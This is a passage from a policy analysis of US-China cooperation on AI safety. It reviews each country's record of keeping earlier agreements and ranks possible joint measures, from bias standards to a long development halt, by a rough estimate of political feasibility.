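Trump seems to recognise that controls can damage relations. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Tang, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, diplomatic concerns were already influencing export controls, though the US gained nothing for AI safety in return.

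### Would either side keep its word?

In the 2015 agreement, both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their own companies. The security firm FireEye counted more than 60 intrusions by suspected Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had started about a year before the agreement, so the agreement was only partly responsible. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. It had no inspectors, and a hacker who steals a design for the army can pass it to a company later.

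China has a better record on narrow promises that others can easily check, though people have found ways around those too. In 2019 it placed all fentanyl-type drugs under legal control, as Xi had promised Trump. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States fell sharply, but Mexican gangs began making the drug from Chinese ingredients. A limit on large training runs could similarly fail if laboratories complied but shifted their effort to better algorithms.

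Beijing also suspends dialogues to punish Washington. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. The climate talks resumed about three months later, after Biden met Xi, but senior military talks did not resume for more than a year. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It could easily suspend the AI talks in the same way. The two governments could agree now to keep the incident channel open whatever else they cancel, since both would need it most during a crisis.

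Beijing has good reasons to doubt Washington as well. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It has also withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Each withdrawal followed a change of president, so American promises are least reliable over the long periods that a halt to AI development might need.

The two countries' records don't rule out a deal, but they suggest that an AI agreement should be short or easy to renew, cover things inspectors can count, and give each side something it would lose by leaving.

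### Ranking the options

Few people have made forecasts about these agreements. The former officials on Kimmel's small panel saw promise in two topics, neither of which was a limit on frontier AI. China-US Focus considers a formal AI treaty unlikely soon. It also doubts that an incident hotline would be useful, because earlier hotlines worked badly, and it expects more from unofficial talks.

The percentages below are rough judgements of how politically feasible each measure is, based on the evidence in this section and the earlier ones rather than on a survey. They don't account for how useful each measure would be.

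| Form of joint action | What would count by the end of 2028 | Rough chance | Main political reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for measuring bias | Engineers from both countries help publish one through an international body | 80% | Ministers don't have to negotiate it |
| Incident channel | Both governments confirm a test message or a real warning | 60% | The presidents have already agreed to it |
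| Exchange of testing methods | Government specialists meet at least three times | 50% | Nobody has to slow down, but either side can cancel |
| Parallel domestic rules | Both countries require tests for dangerous abilities before release | 40% | Neither needs the other's consent, but Trump opposes strong regulation |
| Joint access programme | The two governments fund shared computing for poorer countries | 15% | Each prefers to promote its own technology |
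| Notice of large training runs | Each government warns the other before the biggest runs | 10% | It reveals plans that companies keep secret |
| Short conditional pause | Both governments adopt a trigger and a limit | 5% | It could cost the leader its advantage |
| Cap on data centres | Both governments limit new capacity | 2% | It would hurt companies and customers at once |
| Long halt with inspections | A treaty enters into force | 1% | It needs the Senate, Chinese inspections and years of trust |
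| Joint frontier laboratory | The two governments fund and open one | Below 1% | Washington would have to share the chips and models it now withholds |

Political feasibility drops most after parallel domestic rules. The proposals up to and including those rules leave each country free to race or require it only to regulate its own companies. The access programme would cost little, but the two governments would have to run it together while competing for the same customers. Giving notice of training runs is a smaller step than a pause, but American companies would object to telling Beijing when a new model was coming.

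A conditional pause ranks above a cap because leaders could agree on a trigger without immediately stopping any work. A cap would immediately affect companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The long halt and the joint laboratory rank last because they require the most trust, and the two governments still disagree about who may rent chips in Malaysia.

A serious accident could change this order quickly. After the Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline the following June and, after years of failed negotiations, on a partial nuclear test ban in August. An AI accident that damaged both countries might similarly lead them to agree on a pause. One that started in an American laboratory and harmed only China could instead lead to retaliation, especially if nobody responded on the incident channel.
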